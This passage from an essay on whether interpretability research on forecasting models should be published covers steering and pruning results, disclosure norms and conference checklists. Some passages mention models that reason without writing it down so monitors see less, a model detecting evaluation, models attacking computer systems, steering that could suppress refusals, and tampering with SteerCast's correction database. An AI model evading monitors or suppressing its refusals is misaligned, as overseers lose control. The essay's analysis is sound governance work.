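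A company could therefore run a retrained MOMENT in half the memory, which is a useful but modest saving. It is less clear how much of that saving depends on interpretability, and a comparison with removing the same number of layers at random would help to show this.

### Steering a forecast towards the truth

*SteerCast* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to correct a model's errors. It cites the experiments on Chronos and MOMENT as a precedent, but replaces the "wave" direction with one that points from the model's own forecast towards what actually happened.

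They start with a stretch of training data, x, whose true continuation, y, they already know. They run the model on x followed by y, and again on x followed by the model's own forecast, ŷ. The correction is the difference in internal activity, h, at the end of the two runs:

Δ = h(x, y) − h(x, ŷ)

They store one Δ for each stretch of training data. When the model receives a new series, the program finds the stored stretches that produced the most similar activity, averages their corrections, and adds the result to every layer at every step of the forecast:

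h ← h + λα · Δ/‖Δ‖

Dividing by ‖Δ‖ keeps the direction of the correction and discards its size. As before, λ sets the strength of the edit, and α weakens it when the activity already points in the right direction. The edit has to be gentle, since a λ of 0.01 worked best on the four electricity-transformer datasets where several values were tested, while 0.05 and 0.1 made the forecasts much worse.

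Do and colleagues tested steering on ten datasets and three models, including TimesFM, that they had already tuned for each dataset. They compared it with the tuned model alone and with two other methods that look up similar cases. Steering had the lowest or equal-lowest error in 24 of the 30 combinations of dataset and model, using one set of corrections for every forecast length. It reduced the tuned models' mean squared error by an average of 5.1%. Squaring exaggerates the change, and the typical error fell by roughly 2.6%. The method took 12% more running time and about 5 gigabytes of storage.

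This capability gain came from a paper that used a technique from earlier work on what forecasting models represent to forecast better. Do and colleagues needed the weights and a general method, but they did not need to know what any Δ means, and a named feature such as Mishra's number 4616 would not have helped. So far, interpretability research has improved the performance of forecasting models through its methods and very little through circuit-level findings.

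### Who loses when a forecast improves?

Any harm from a better or cheaper forecaster would come from how people use it. The usual fear about capability gains is that they lead to an AI system people can't control, and a more accurate Chronos doesn't bring that much closer.

In markets, whoever trades against the better forecast loses. Suppose power for tomorrow evening costs $50 a megawatt-hour today and will cost $90 on the spot market because demand will be higher than most people expect. A trader who foresees this buys 100 megawatts for one hour and makes $4,000 at the seller's expense. A utility with the same forecast would have bought the power itself and saved the $4,000. Publishing the method gives it to both of them, so it mainly harms traders who had a private advantage. Publication could also lead many firms to rely on the same model and make the same mistake at once, which would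 harm everyone.

On one of the datasets in *SteerCast*, daily exchange rates, squared error fell by 1% to 19%, depending on the model. This doesn't mean that anyone could make money from these forecasts, because a currency trader has to beat the market price, which is much harder than beating an earlier model.

Military planners forecast fuel use, weather and demand for spare parts. The US Army helped fund the work of Wiliński and colleagues, as did American science and health agencies, but this shows only some military interest. Their pruned Chronos happened to predict sales of car parts better than the original, with the error falling from 0.90 to 0.82. Better supplies would help an army against its opponents, and whether that is harmful overall depends on the army. An army can already afford to run the unpruned model, so a version that needs less computing gives it almost no advantage,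 and a few per cent more accuracy gives it a small one.

Computing time matters most in surveillance, because it requires so many forecasts. A government could forecast each household's electricity use and look into any home that departs from its usual pattern. At the speed measured for Chronos, a million forecasts run one after another would take 16.7 hours, and the pruned version would save 52 minutes. If pruning really did cut the time by 52%, the job would take eight hours, and a machine could cover twice as many homes. Pruning can also make a model less useful for this purpose. Wiliński and colleagues found that it badly damaged MOMENT's ability to detect anomalies, lowering the main score by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

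Surveillance also gives the people it harms the least say. A utility can buy the same forecaster the trader uses, but a household gains nothing from owning a copy of the model used to monitor it. The improvements published so far are too small to change what a government can do, but a method that made forecasts a hundred times cheaper would deserve more thought.

The wider debate about capability applies fully to language-model forecasters, because improving the underlying model would improve its forecasts and everything else it does.

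### Four positions from 2023

H3 was one of the reasons the debate over whether to publish interpretability work intensified. In 2023, several researchers gave their views on LessWrong, some under first names only. All of them were thinking mainly about language models.

Lucius argued that interpretability's potential for harm grows with its usefulness. He thought it had not sped up AI because it had barely begun to work, so its record so far was no reassurance about later research. To align a powerful model, people might need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in C, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Anyone who understood models that well could probably also design far better ones, since developers had found the current designs largely by guesswork. A similar comment in the debate compared the problem to quantum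 mechanics, which does not divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs.

Richard thought that researchers should publish almost all of this work. He ranked the danger far below other things the field should worry about, and suspected that people who objected were following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities and had not estimated the actual effect. Very few people worked on interpretability and a great many worked on capabilities, which supports his view, because an extra paper could noticeably speed up interpretability research while barely affecting capabilities research. Others in the debate added that interpretability tools improve when many people use them, report problems and fix them, which secrecy prevents. The argument for publishing is strong for an ordinary paper but weaker for a rare breakthrough, and according to the post that hosted the debate,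 a few publishing decisions would probably account for most of the impact.

Neel Nanda, who went on to lead interpretability research at Google DeepMind, cared more about what people choose to study. He thought that if publishing a result would do net harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wanted researchers to gain status for understanding models rather than for raising their scores, and he told newcomers to stop worrying because a first project was unlikely to affect capabilities at all. He still asked whether a result would directly help someone improve models without adding to anyone's understanding. His approach is hard to apply to the pruning and steering papers. Wiliński and colleagues set out to understand forecasting models and to make them more efficient in the same study, and nobody could have fully predicted in 2024 that another group would adapt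 their steering method to improve accuracy.

Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, doubted that interpretability was the right category to ask about. He argued that basic research of any kind can improve AI, that different kinds of interpretability differ greatly, and that techniques that make a model easier to read often make it perform worse. Meanwhile, training with human feedback, which safety researchers had helped develop, was changing the whole industry. Chinchilla supports his view because it improved models a great deal without any interpretability, as does the contrast between SteerCast, which is a general method, and a label for one feature in Chronos. McKernon and Shovelain want more caution overall but reach a similar conclusion, since they regard a very detailed study of one model as unlikely to advance capabilities.

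Casper's position fits the evidence on forecasting models best. Lucius may still be right about language models, where much more is at stake. Nanda agreed with Lucius that really understanding a model would probably improve both safety and capability, but expected the net effect to be far better than that of most capability work.

### Tools that work, at least partly

By 2026, interpretability had become useful, though not in the way Lucius described. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on such tools. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

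The change is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor can learn less from what they write. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate misbehaviour, including incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems.

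Google DeepMind's team made a similar shift a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results, as described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025). In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one of the studies that influenced him was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested. He still emphasizes choosing the right research, as he did in the 2023 debate, but he now considers what works as well as what is safe.

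Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a method for reading the concepts represented in a language model's middle layers, which they released with code. It reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. A safety team could use it to detect plans that don't appear in the model's output, and a capability team could use it to find the step where the model's reasoning goes wrong.

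Some researchers still pursue full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern networks are readable without a sparse autoencoder. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, an early image classifier, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata finds that after later design changes, with the same model size and training data, people can easily interpret 99 to 100% of them. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, it counts against Casper's point that readable models tend to perform worse, because engineers made those changes to help networks learn. It doesn't show that publishing explanations speeds up progress, though, because the design improved before researchers understood the neurons.

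The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. OpenAI could want the research for safety, for better models or for both.

All this makes the capability argument somewhat stronger than it was in 2023. The easiest reply then was that interpretability did not work and so could not help anyone, but this no longer holds for language models. A tool that traces the cause of unwanted behaviour helps a developer fix a product, and a monitor may let a company release a model it would otherwise have held back. Nanda predicted in 2023 that using interpretability to steer training would raise both capability and safety.

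The strict version of Lucius's claim is less well supported. He expected interpretability to become useful for safety only once it provided an understanding deep enough to also transform model design. Monitors became useful without that understanding. They detect what a model represents without explaining how the model computes it, so a person could learn that a model represents its situation as a test without learning how to build a better model. The large jump that Lucius feared may still come if someone achieves the deeper understanding, and nothing since 2023 rules it out.

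Withholding papers would also do less than participants in the 2023 debate assumed, because much of the strongest work now happens inside the companies that build the leading models. The participants already disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to help colleagues improve the company's models. If such a team finds something that makes models more capable, its company can use the result the same day, and not publishing it only delays competitors.

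Very little of this applies to time-series or weather models. No one has reported a production monitor built on the features of Chronos or GraphCast. Pruning has halved the size of one model but made it only about 5% faster, and steering has cut forecast errors by a few per cent on average. A researcher who finds a new circuit in a demand model has little reason to withhold it for fear of making demand models better. If there is a reason to pause, it is that the circuit might help someone make a particular forecast worse.

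## Proposed rules for publishing, delaying or withholding research

A published circuit could help people who want to distort a forecast, people who want to protect it, or both. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the factors that decide which side gains more. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the ordinary benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a paper that does badly on these factors might still be worth publishing.

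### Who gains from a published result?

A paper is little help to attackers who would have made the discovery themselves or heard about it from other attackers. It is also little help to those who don't read research, don't understand it or lack the equipment to use it. The attackers who gain most have enough skill to apply the result but not enough to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

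Suppose that 100 people want to distort a utility's demand forecast. Ten could find a weakness in the model on their own, and 60 couldn't exploit it even with a paper that describes it, so the paper helps the other 30. Releasing a script that carries out the attack might help 40 of the 60 as well, which would raise the number of people helped to 70 but make no difference to the ten experts.

Defenders gain from publication if they did not already know about the weakness and can do something about it. A superficial change can remove some weaknesses, but others are fundamental to how the system works. If nobody can remove a weakness, detecting attacks may be enough. Someone also has to spread the solution, which is easier if one company can change its own website than if thousands of people must each replace something. Publication can also help by prompting more people to look for a solution.

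Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers with a risky paper ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. They would ignore two arguments that authors sometimes make, that the paper does no harm because another group would soon publish the same result, or because earlier papers already contain most of it. This makes sense for unpublished results, since ten groups that each expect the others to publish could together release something none of them wanted public. The proposal is less convincing when the results are already in print, because a rule for new papers can't withdraw old ones.

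### Software patches and master keys

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, at least after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe think their factors explain why this works. Programmers can often patch the code within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches many users through automatic updates. Attackers are also quite likely to find the flaw themselves, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

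Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Research on uranium enrichment is a worse case, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

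Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is less like software than AI researchers tend to assume. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit as they would a software flaw. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to monitor calls, and attackers can train their own systems to evade it. They tentatively conclude that publication will help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of AI research, and that this will happen more often than in computer security.

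Their argument only partly applies to forecasting models. Most of the attacks described earlier target data and software, which a weather centre or utility can change, rather than social habits. Planting news articles to fool a language-model forecaster is more like the fake-voice example, because the forecaster is useful only if news can change its forecasts. In every case, defenders still need a fix that works, and a trained model is harder to correct than ordinary code.

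### Coordinated disclosure

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) distinguish between what to release, when to release it, and to whom. Coordinated disclosure mainly concerns the timing and the audience. Someone who finds a software vulnerability tells the software's maker and withholds the details from the public until a patch is ready. Aaron Gokaslan, a computer scientist interviewed by Shevlane and Dafoe, said the delay is usually around a month.

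With AI, it is often unclear whom to tell. Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, gives the example of a technique for making realistic fake videos. The technique exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so there is no maintainer to notify. The inventor could tell researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one, and asking around for the right person could reveal that the technique exists.

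A researcher could report a finding about a forecasting model to its developer, which for Chronos-2 is Amazon. The utilities that use Chronos-2 are harder to reach, because anyone can download it.

Reaching a developer can also take some effort. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Someone who finds a flaw affecting several companies' models usually has to tell each company separately.

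*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would receive reports in a standard format and pass them to everyone concerned. Organisations would subscribe to tags. For example, Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". The paper also recommends rules of engagement that set out what outside testers may do, and a safe harbour to protect testers who follow those rules in good faith.

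Longpre and colleagues have built a tool along these lines, called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. A reporter fills in one form with six required fields and receives a standard report. The reporter chooses who sees it, and can send it privately or have FLARE-AI pass it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

FLARE-AI accepts reports about any AI system, including forecasting models, but each report must describe a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A blind spot that makes a demand model miss sudden cold snaps might qualify, but a feature that tracks cyclones probably would not, because nothing is wrong with it.

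A developer often can't patch a trained model, because a weakness may be spread over millions of weights instead of a few lines of code, where a software flaw may sit. Retraining on altered data can help, and in the traffic study described earlier it removed most of the damage but not all. If Amazon released corrected weights for Chronos-2, each utility would have to download them and repeat any training on its own records, and some would not bother.

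Defenders can use a warning even when there is no patch. A utility could check its most recent meter readings more closely or compare the forecast with one from a different model. Defenders need time to do this before the details become public, which is a reason to delay publication. But without a patch to end the delay, the finder and the developer have to agree on another endpoint, such as a fixed date, or the delay could last indefinitely.

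### Staged release and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews, so it published a paper and a small version but withheld the largest version for about eight months. It called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

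In a staged release, the developer alone decides what to release and when. Everyone gets a weaker version at the same time, and the developer watches how people use it before releasing a stronger one. There is no flaw to repair, but the developer hopes other people will use the delay to prepare, for example by building software that detects machine-written text.

Gokaslan and another master's student at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this made openness more important, because researchers needed the models to build defences. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite Zachary Lipton, who suggested that the decision to withhold GPT-2 was either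 futile or a way to attract publicity.

Although the students succeeded, few people who want to write fake reviews could rebuild a language model. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a release decision should consider all potential attackers, not only the most capable. Partnership on AI likewise presents delays as a way to make misuse harder and gain time, not to prevent it permanently. A delay helps only if people use the extra time, and a competitor could use it to release a similar system without safeguards.

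A team at the University of Washington chose a different kind of restriction for Grover, a model it built to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat. For several months, researchers could request the largest version by email, and then the team released it to everyone. Grover could also help detect fake articles. But when the team removed the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, so an attacker with a copy of the detector could use it to choose which articles to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to give a detector to everyone. The same reasoning could apply to a program that checks a utility's data for tampering.

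On its project page, Partnership on AI describes several ways to decide when a delay should end.

| Strategy | When the authors release more |
|---|---|
| Delayed release | When they are satisfied that protections are in place |
| Staged release | After seeing how people use a less advanced version |
| Evented release | When something happens outside, such as another group coming close to publishing |
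| Timed release | On a date they announce in advance |
| Periodic evaluation | Perhaps after a review, whose date they announce in advance |

A timed release is the easiest for outsiders to enforce, because they can see whether the authors published on schedule. The other strategies leave more to the authors' judgement, which makes them more flexible but easier to abuse.

Authors who delay a paper may lose credit to a group that publishes first. Partnership on AI suggests that they publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but once the paper is released, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the file has not changed since the hash was published. A journal could also accept a paper and hold it until an agreed date, and authors could keep a log of delayed papers to show employers. The log would matter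 most to junior researchers, who need publications to find their next job.

### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups. Most call for authors to disclose more, and the white paper reserves withholding research for rare cases.

Individual researchers are the first group, and each of their papers should state what it contributes and why, what consequences it might have, and how much computing the work used, which helps readers judge how easily an attacker could repeat it. Papers that contribute more should discuss consequences at greater length. Authors should concentrate on what their own work adds and cite other papers for the general risks, which is close to the idea of marginal uplift. Researchers should also discuss possible harms with colleagues throughout a project.

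Research leaders, such as lab heads, should ask about harms when a project begins, while changing direction is still easy. They should also praise people who point out risks. Researchers may otherwise keep quiet for fear of losing funding, having a paper rejected, or seeing another group publish first while a review delays their own work.

Conferences and journals should have their ordinary reviewers judge how well a paper discusses its consequences. A separate group with broader expertise should decide whether the few papers that raise serious concerns are too dangerous to publish. It could ask the authors to remove some details, release the work in stages or share the code only with vetted people.

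This arrangement still depends a good deal on authors, who may misjudge the risks of their own work. The white paper describes researchers as the leading experts on their own work, but Partnership on AI acknowledges on its project page that they rarely have training in risk assessment. A specialist in neural networks may know little about how a trader could profit from a wrong demand forecast. Authors also have a reason to play down the worst risks if a frank account could get their paper rejected. Their discussion of risks might miss something important and falsely reassure readers, or it might give attackers ideas.

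Partnership on AI says the separate group should consider more than the risks that authors list when making its decision. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020) suggests panels of outside experts and a network of peers who would consider how a result might affect people in very different social positions. It also recommends keeping a record of papers that reviewers reject as too risky, including their subjects and the authors' institutions, so that others can check whether the process is fair.

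Outside review is probably the best available check on authors, but it needs enough qualified reviewers. Partnership on AI says that AI's peer reviewers are already overstretched, and a paper on demand forecasting would also need a reviewer who understands electricity markets. Experience in biology is also mixed. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity once recommended removing parts of some bird flu research, then reversed its advice after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the researchers and journals would have followed the original recommendation.

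### Differential publishing

The researchers who hosted the 2023 debate on LessWrong wanted a rule specifically for interpretability. They proposed that authors first judge how much a result could speed up AI, ideally with advice from someone more senior, and then choose its audience accordingly. The smallest audience is a few trusted people given a private document. The next is readers of LessWrong or the related Alignment Forum, many of whom care about AI safety. A public preprint reaches more academics, and a major conference reaches more still.

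Authors can widen the audience for their research later but can't narrow it, because readers keep copies. Authors may also misjudge how many people will read it, since a popular thread on social media can bring a forum post more readers than many conference papers have.

The hosts thought that basic insights into how networks work carried the most risk, because these could lead to better designs. They considered methods for detecting what a model represents less risky, and another example of a circuit very low risk. This ranking makes sense for capability gains, but the order could be reversed for attacks on forecasts. A description of a blind spot in one utility's model would not help anyone build better AI, yet it could be more useful to an attacker than anything else they could read.

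Sharing research only within a trusted circle harms newcomers, who are usually outside it. They can't learn from work they never see, and they need to publish their own to find jobs or funding. Restricting access also makes results harder to check. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results couldn't be compared. Readers could not have suspected that reconstruction error inflated the results for Chronos if Mishra had not published the figures.

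Supporters of restricted sharing have suggested some remedies. One participant in the debate proposed invitation-only workshops to bring in new people and a website where authors choose who can read each paper. Partnership on AI suggests a pool of experts who sign confidentiality agreements and advise on difficult publication decisions. They could also check results before release. None of this fully solves the problem for newcomers, because someone still has to decide whom to trust, and people with no published work have little evidence to offer that they are trustworthy.

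### Soares's closed network

A stricter proposal came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he suggests a network of people from different organisations who share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to build more capable AI. The network would withhold from outsiders any finding that could significantly advance AI, with no set release date.

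Soares did not want interpretability researchers to stop publishing immediately, because he guessed that they were still far from dangerous insights and that secrecy would hinder the field's growth. He expected that to change if interpretability became good enough to make a real difference to safety. He also thought it was more urgent to stop publishing research that directly makes AI more capable.

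A commenter on the post described how the network might work. Once their research seemed to be succeeding, members would work only with people who had signed a confidentiality agreement or at least promised to keep the work private. They would keep a central list of trusted people and organisations, use different levels of security for different findings, and perhaps talk on a forum outside the public internet. The commenter admitted this would slow research but had no better idea.

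Another commenter objected that secrecy stops tools from improving through use, a point also made in the LessWrong debate. The commenter gave the example of PyTorch, free software for building neural networks, which became good because thousands of people contributed to it. The commenter would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models and did so.

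The same commenter conceded that secrecy would do less harm if progress depended on one big insight. A network could therefore release its tools and keep only its rare insights private. This policy would have done little to prevent the capability gains in forecasting so far, which came from general methods such as steering.

A large network would also struggle to keep a secret. Suppose that each of 50 members has a 1% chance of leaking a finding in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is

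1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% in one year, and 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78% in three years.

A network of ten would have only a 26% chance of a leak within three years, but it would include fewer people who could use the finding or notice a mistake in it.

Whittlestone and Ovadya raise the broader concern that less openness could concentrate control of AI in a few wealthy research groups and countries. A company could also claim to be preventing misuse when it is really protecting its commercial secrets. They think established institutions with a recognised right to make publication decisions could reduce both dangers. Soares's network would have no such authority over its members, who could break their promise at any time unless they had signed a binding agreement.

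The promise has little to do with forecasting. It would bar members from using a finding to build a better language model, but not from trading on a blind spot in a utility's demand model. A network for forecasting research would need a different promise and would have to include the utilities and weather services that could act on a warning.

### What machine-learning researchers thought in 2019

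Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 people in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The survey described pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of having informed and serious discussions about the ethics of publishing. That is a fairly mild proposal, and someone could support it but oppose giving a panel the power to block a paper.

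Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share three of seven parts of their work, so at most about 225 people rated each part. Eighty-four percent said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% said the same about the trained model. Respondents also thought researchers should almost always share their results and a detailed description of their methods.

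With a sample of 524, the 59% figure has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The 83% who did not take part are a bigger source of uncertainty. Respondents were more likely than the others to work in academia, and their papers scored lower on a standard citation-based measure of influence. People who knew or cared more about AI safety were also more likely to support review. If they were also more likely to answer the survey, the true level of support was lower than 59%. The answers are also seven years old and predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what researchers think now.

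The respondents were most willing to let authors withhold the trained model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Authors who study a circuit in Chronos or GraphCast cannot withhold the model, because the weights are already public. To limit the risk, they would have to withhold the results or the details of the method, which the respondents most wanted everyone to share.

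## What authors, laboratories and conferences do in practice

Researchers who study how forecasting models work internally usually publish their findings in full, often with the code, and rarely mention misuse. This is close to the view of most machine-learning researchers in the 2019 survey, who thought that authors should share their methods and results.

### Impact statements and code

An impact statement is a short passage, usually at the end of a paper, in which researchers discuss how their work might affect society. The table compares seven papers' coverage of misuse and whether their code is available.

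The first four papers in the table are studies described earlier that map or steer a forecasting model's internal activity. In the fifth, *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models*, Boileau, Helluy and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models to describe a series in words, such as whether it is rising and how noisy it is. They did not study the models' internal activity, but the paper is included because its impact statement is a common type. The last two papers are included for comparison. They are the attack on GenCast by Imgrund and colleagues, and *Look Before You Steer*, a study of language models by Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026). Seven hand-picked papers are not a representative sample, so the table can't show how common each practice is.

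| Paper | Subject | What the researchers write about misuse | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacMillan and Ouellette | Features in GraphCast | No impact statement | Public |
| Liu and colleagues | Cyclone features in GraphCast | No impact statement | Public, with the trained autoencoders |
| Mishra | Features in Chronos | No impact statement | No link |
| Do and colleagues | Steering to improve forecasts (SteerCast) | They foresee no direct path to malicious use | Submitted with the paper |
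| Boileau and colleagues | Describing series in words | Nothing they feel they must highlight | On request by email |
| Imgrund and colleagues | Attack on GenCast | Possible harms, defences, and a disclosure to the developers | Public |
| Khan and colleagues | Steering language models | They call the method dual-use | Promised after a safety review |

Public code is common elsewhere in the field too. Yıldırım, for example, has put the complete code for the PatchTST experiments online.

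How much a release helps a reader depends on what it contains. Liu and colleagues archived their autoencoders as well as their code, so anyone can load the right autoencoder and find feature 613, which best matches the positions of cyclones. Mishra gives the number of the most damaging feature in Chronos, but that number is of little use without the autoencoder, and Mishra doesn't link to it. Mishra trained the autoencoder on activations from about 100,000 stretches of data.

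Mishra gives no reason for leaving out the code, and nothing in the paper suggests that caution was the reason. Without the code, it is harder to check the results and to tell whether reconstruction error inflated them.

Researchers seem to disclose what a conference or journal asks for and little else. The machine-learning conference ICLR has a policy on the use of language models, so Mishra discloses in an appendix that Claude and an OpenAI writing tool helped draft the paper and produce code for the experiments. Liu and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest and list where to find every dataset. Neither paper mentions misuse. Do and colleagues discuss it at some length, in answer to a direct question.

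### What NeurIPS asks

That question comes from NeurIPS, which has authors complete a checklist of 16 questions. They answer each one "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a short justification.

NeurIPS asks whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, image generators or scraped datasets. For SteerCast, Do and colleagues answer "N/A" because it builds on forecasting models that others have already released, and they tested it on public data.

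This answer is reasonable, but the question covers only models and data, not findings. Someone could publish a detailed account of the worst blind spot in a utility's demand model, release no model or data, and truthfully answer "N/A".

A broader question covers possible harms to society. Under the guidelines, authors should consider harm from a system that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from deliberate misuse. Surveillance is one example given. Authors should point out any "direct path" to a harmful use but may ignore remote ones. A paper on better image generators might therefore mention fake videos, but a paper on a general way to train networks faster need not.

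Do and colleagues place SteerCast in the second group. They call it foundational research and see "no foreseeable misuse beyond standard forecasting deployment". They warn that forecasts can mislead people in rare or changing conditions, so they should not replace human judgement. They also warn against careless release of SteerCast's database, which stores a summary of the model's internal activity for each stretch of training data. This is the most specific warning in any of the five forecasting papers, and it could matter a good deal if the training data were household meter readings.

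The answer misses one possible misuse. SteerCast corrects a forecast by adding stored directions that point from the model's own forecast, ŷ, towards the true outcome, y. An intruder could replace y with a false outcome, y*, and store

Δ* = h(x, y*) − h(x, ŷ).

The program would then push forecasts towards y* whenever it processed a similar series. Checking the model's weights would not reveal the tampering, because the intruder would have changed only the database. SteerCast limits the size of each correction, so the effect might be small, and nobody has tested this attack. An intruder with that much access could probably do damage in simpler ways. Still, the database is a new place to tamper with a forecast, so a utility that adopted SteerCast would need to protect it.

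Most of the NeurIPS checklist encourages openness. Five questions cover whether authors have explained how to reproduce their results, provided data and code, given their experimental settings, reported their computing resources and documented anything new they release. Only the safeguards question is mainly about restricting a release. Authors can still be cautious, because reviewers may not reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution. If outsiders can't download a model, the guidelines allow limited access, for example for registered users.

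### Does anyone check the answers?

NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, and its reviewers can see the answers. Its guidelines warn authors that reviewers will judge a paper unfavorably if its claims go beyond its results. NeurIPS is less strict about safeguards, acknowledging that they are hard to provide and asking for a good-faith effort.

A reviewer who notices an ethical problem can refer the paper to separate ethics reviewers. But someone who can judge whether SteerCast lowers forecast errors may never have thought about how an intruder would use its database, and so may miss the problem.

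ICML asks for an impact statement but makes it easy for authors to avoid discussing specific consequences. Its template supplies two sentences for papers whose consequences are the usual ones for machine learning, including a statement that there are many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Boileau and colleagues, who presented their work at an ICML workshop, use both sentences word for word. ICML also encourages authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warns that the standard wording will be visible if someone later refers the paper for ethics review.

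The standard wording is probably adequate for that paper. The researchers trained their models on 180 artificial series, and it is hard to see how anyone could do harm with a model that describes a line as rising and noisy. But the same two sentences would look just as acceptable in a paper whose researchers were hiding a risk or had not thought about one.

ICLR encourages but does not require an ethics statement for papers that raise concerns, which is probably why Mishra's paper includes a statement on the use of language models but none on misuse. MacMillan and Ouellette released their GraphCast study as a preprint, so they had no conference form to fill in.

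### How researchers on language models handle the same question

Khan and colleagues also presented their paper at an ICML workshop, a year after Boileau's, but wrote a much fuller statement. They studied how hard it is to steer features that make a language model refuse dangerous requests. As in the experiments on Chronos, they added multiples of each feature's direction to the model's activations, looking for the smallest multiple that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They then tried to predict that multiple without running the model, from how similar the feature's direction was to those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the autoencoder.

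Features in crowded areas usually needed a weaker push. The pattern was clearest in a Google Gemma model with 9 billion weights, where the correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55. A correlation of −1 would mean that the more crowded a feature was, the weaker the push it needed, without exception. In a Qwen model, crowding was unrelated to the strength that the responsive features required.

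Khan and colleagues write that their method could make it easier to suppress refusals, and they "acknowledge this dual-use risk explicitly". They add that a safety team could use the same ranking to find features that need monitoring. Their experiments only strengthened refusals. They plan to test suppressing them, which is what an attacker would want, so the risk is plausible but has not yet been measured.

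They also promise to release their code "contingent on safety review before publication", but don't say who will review it or what would make it fail. The delay may have little effect, because the paper gives the formula for crowding and the autoencoders for Gemma are public. A competent programmer could write the missing code in an afternoon, and an ordinary laptop could calculate the ranking in minutes.

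*Steering LLMs?* (2026) acknowledges in its impact statement that better steering could bring out dangerous abilities in open language models, but calls the extra risk "insignificant compared to standard finetuning approaches". In other words, anyone with the weights can already retrain the model to misbehave. This argument from marginal uplift is more informative than a bare "N/A" or a promise of review because readers can test it by comparing steering with finetuning.

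The contrast with forecasting papers is partly due to their subject. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, so a method that might undo this training has an obvious misuse. GraphCast has no such training to undo. The contrast is also partly due to selection, since this section includes these two papers because they discuss misuse.

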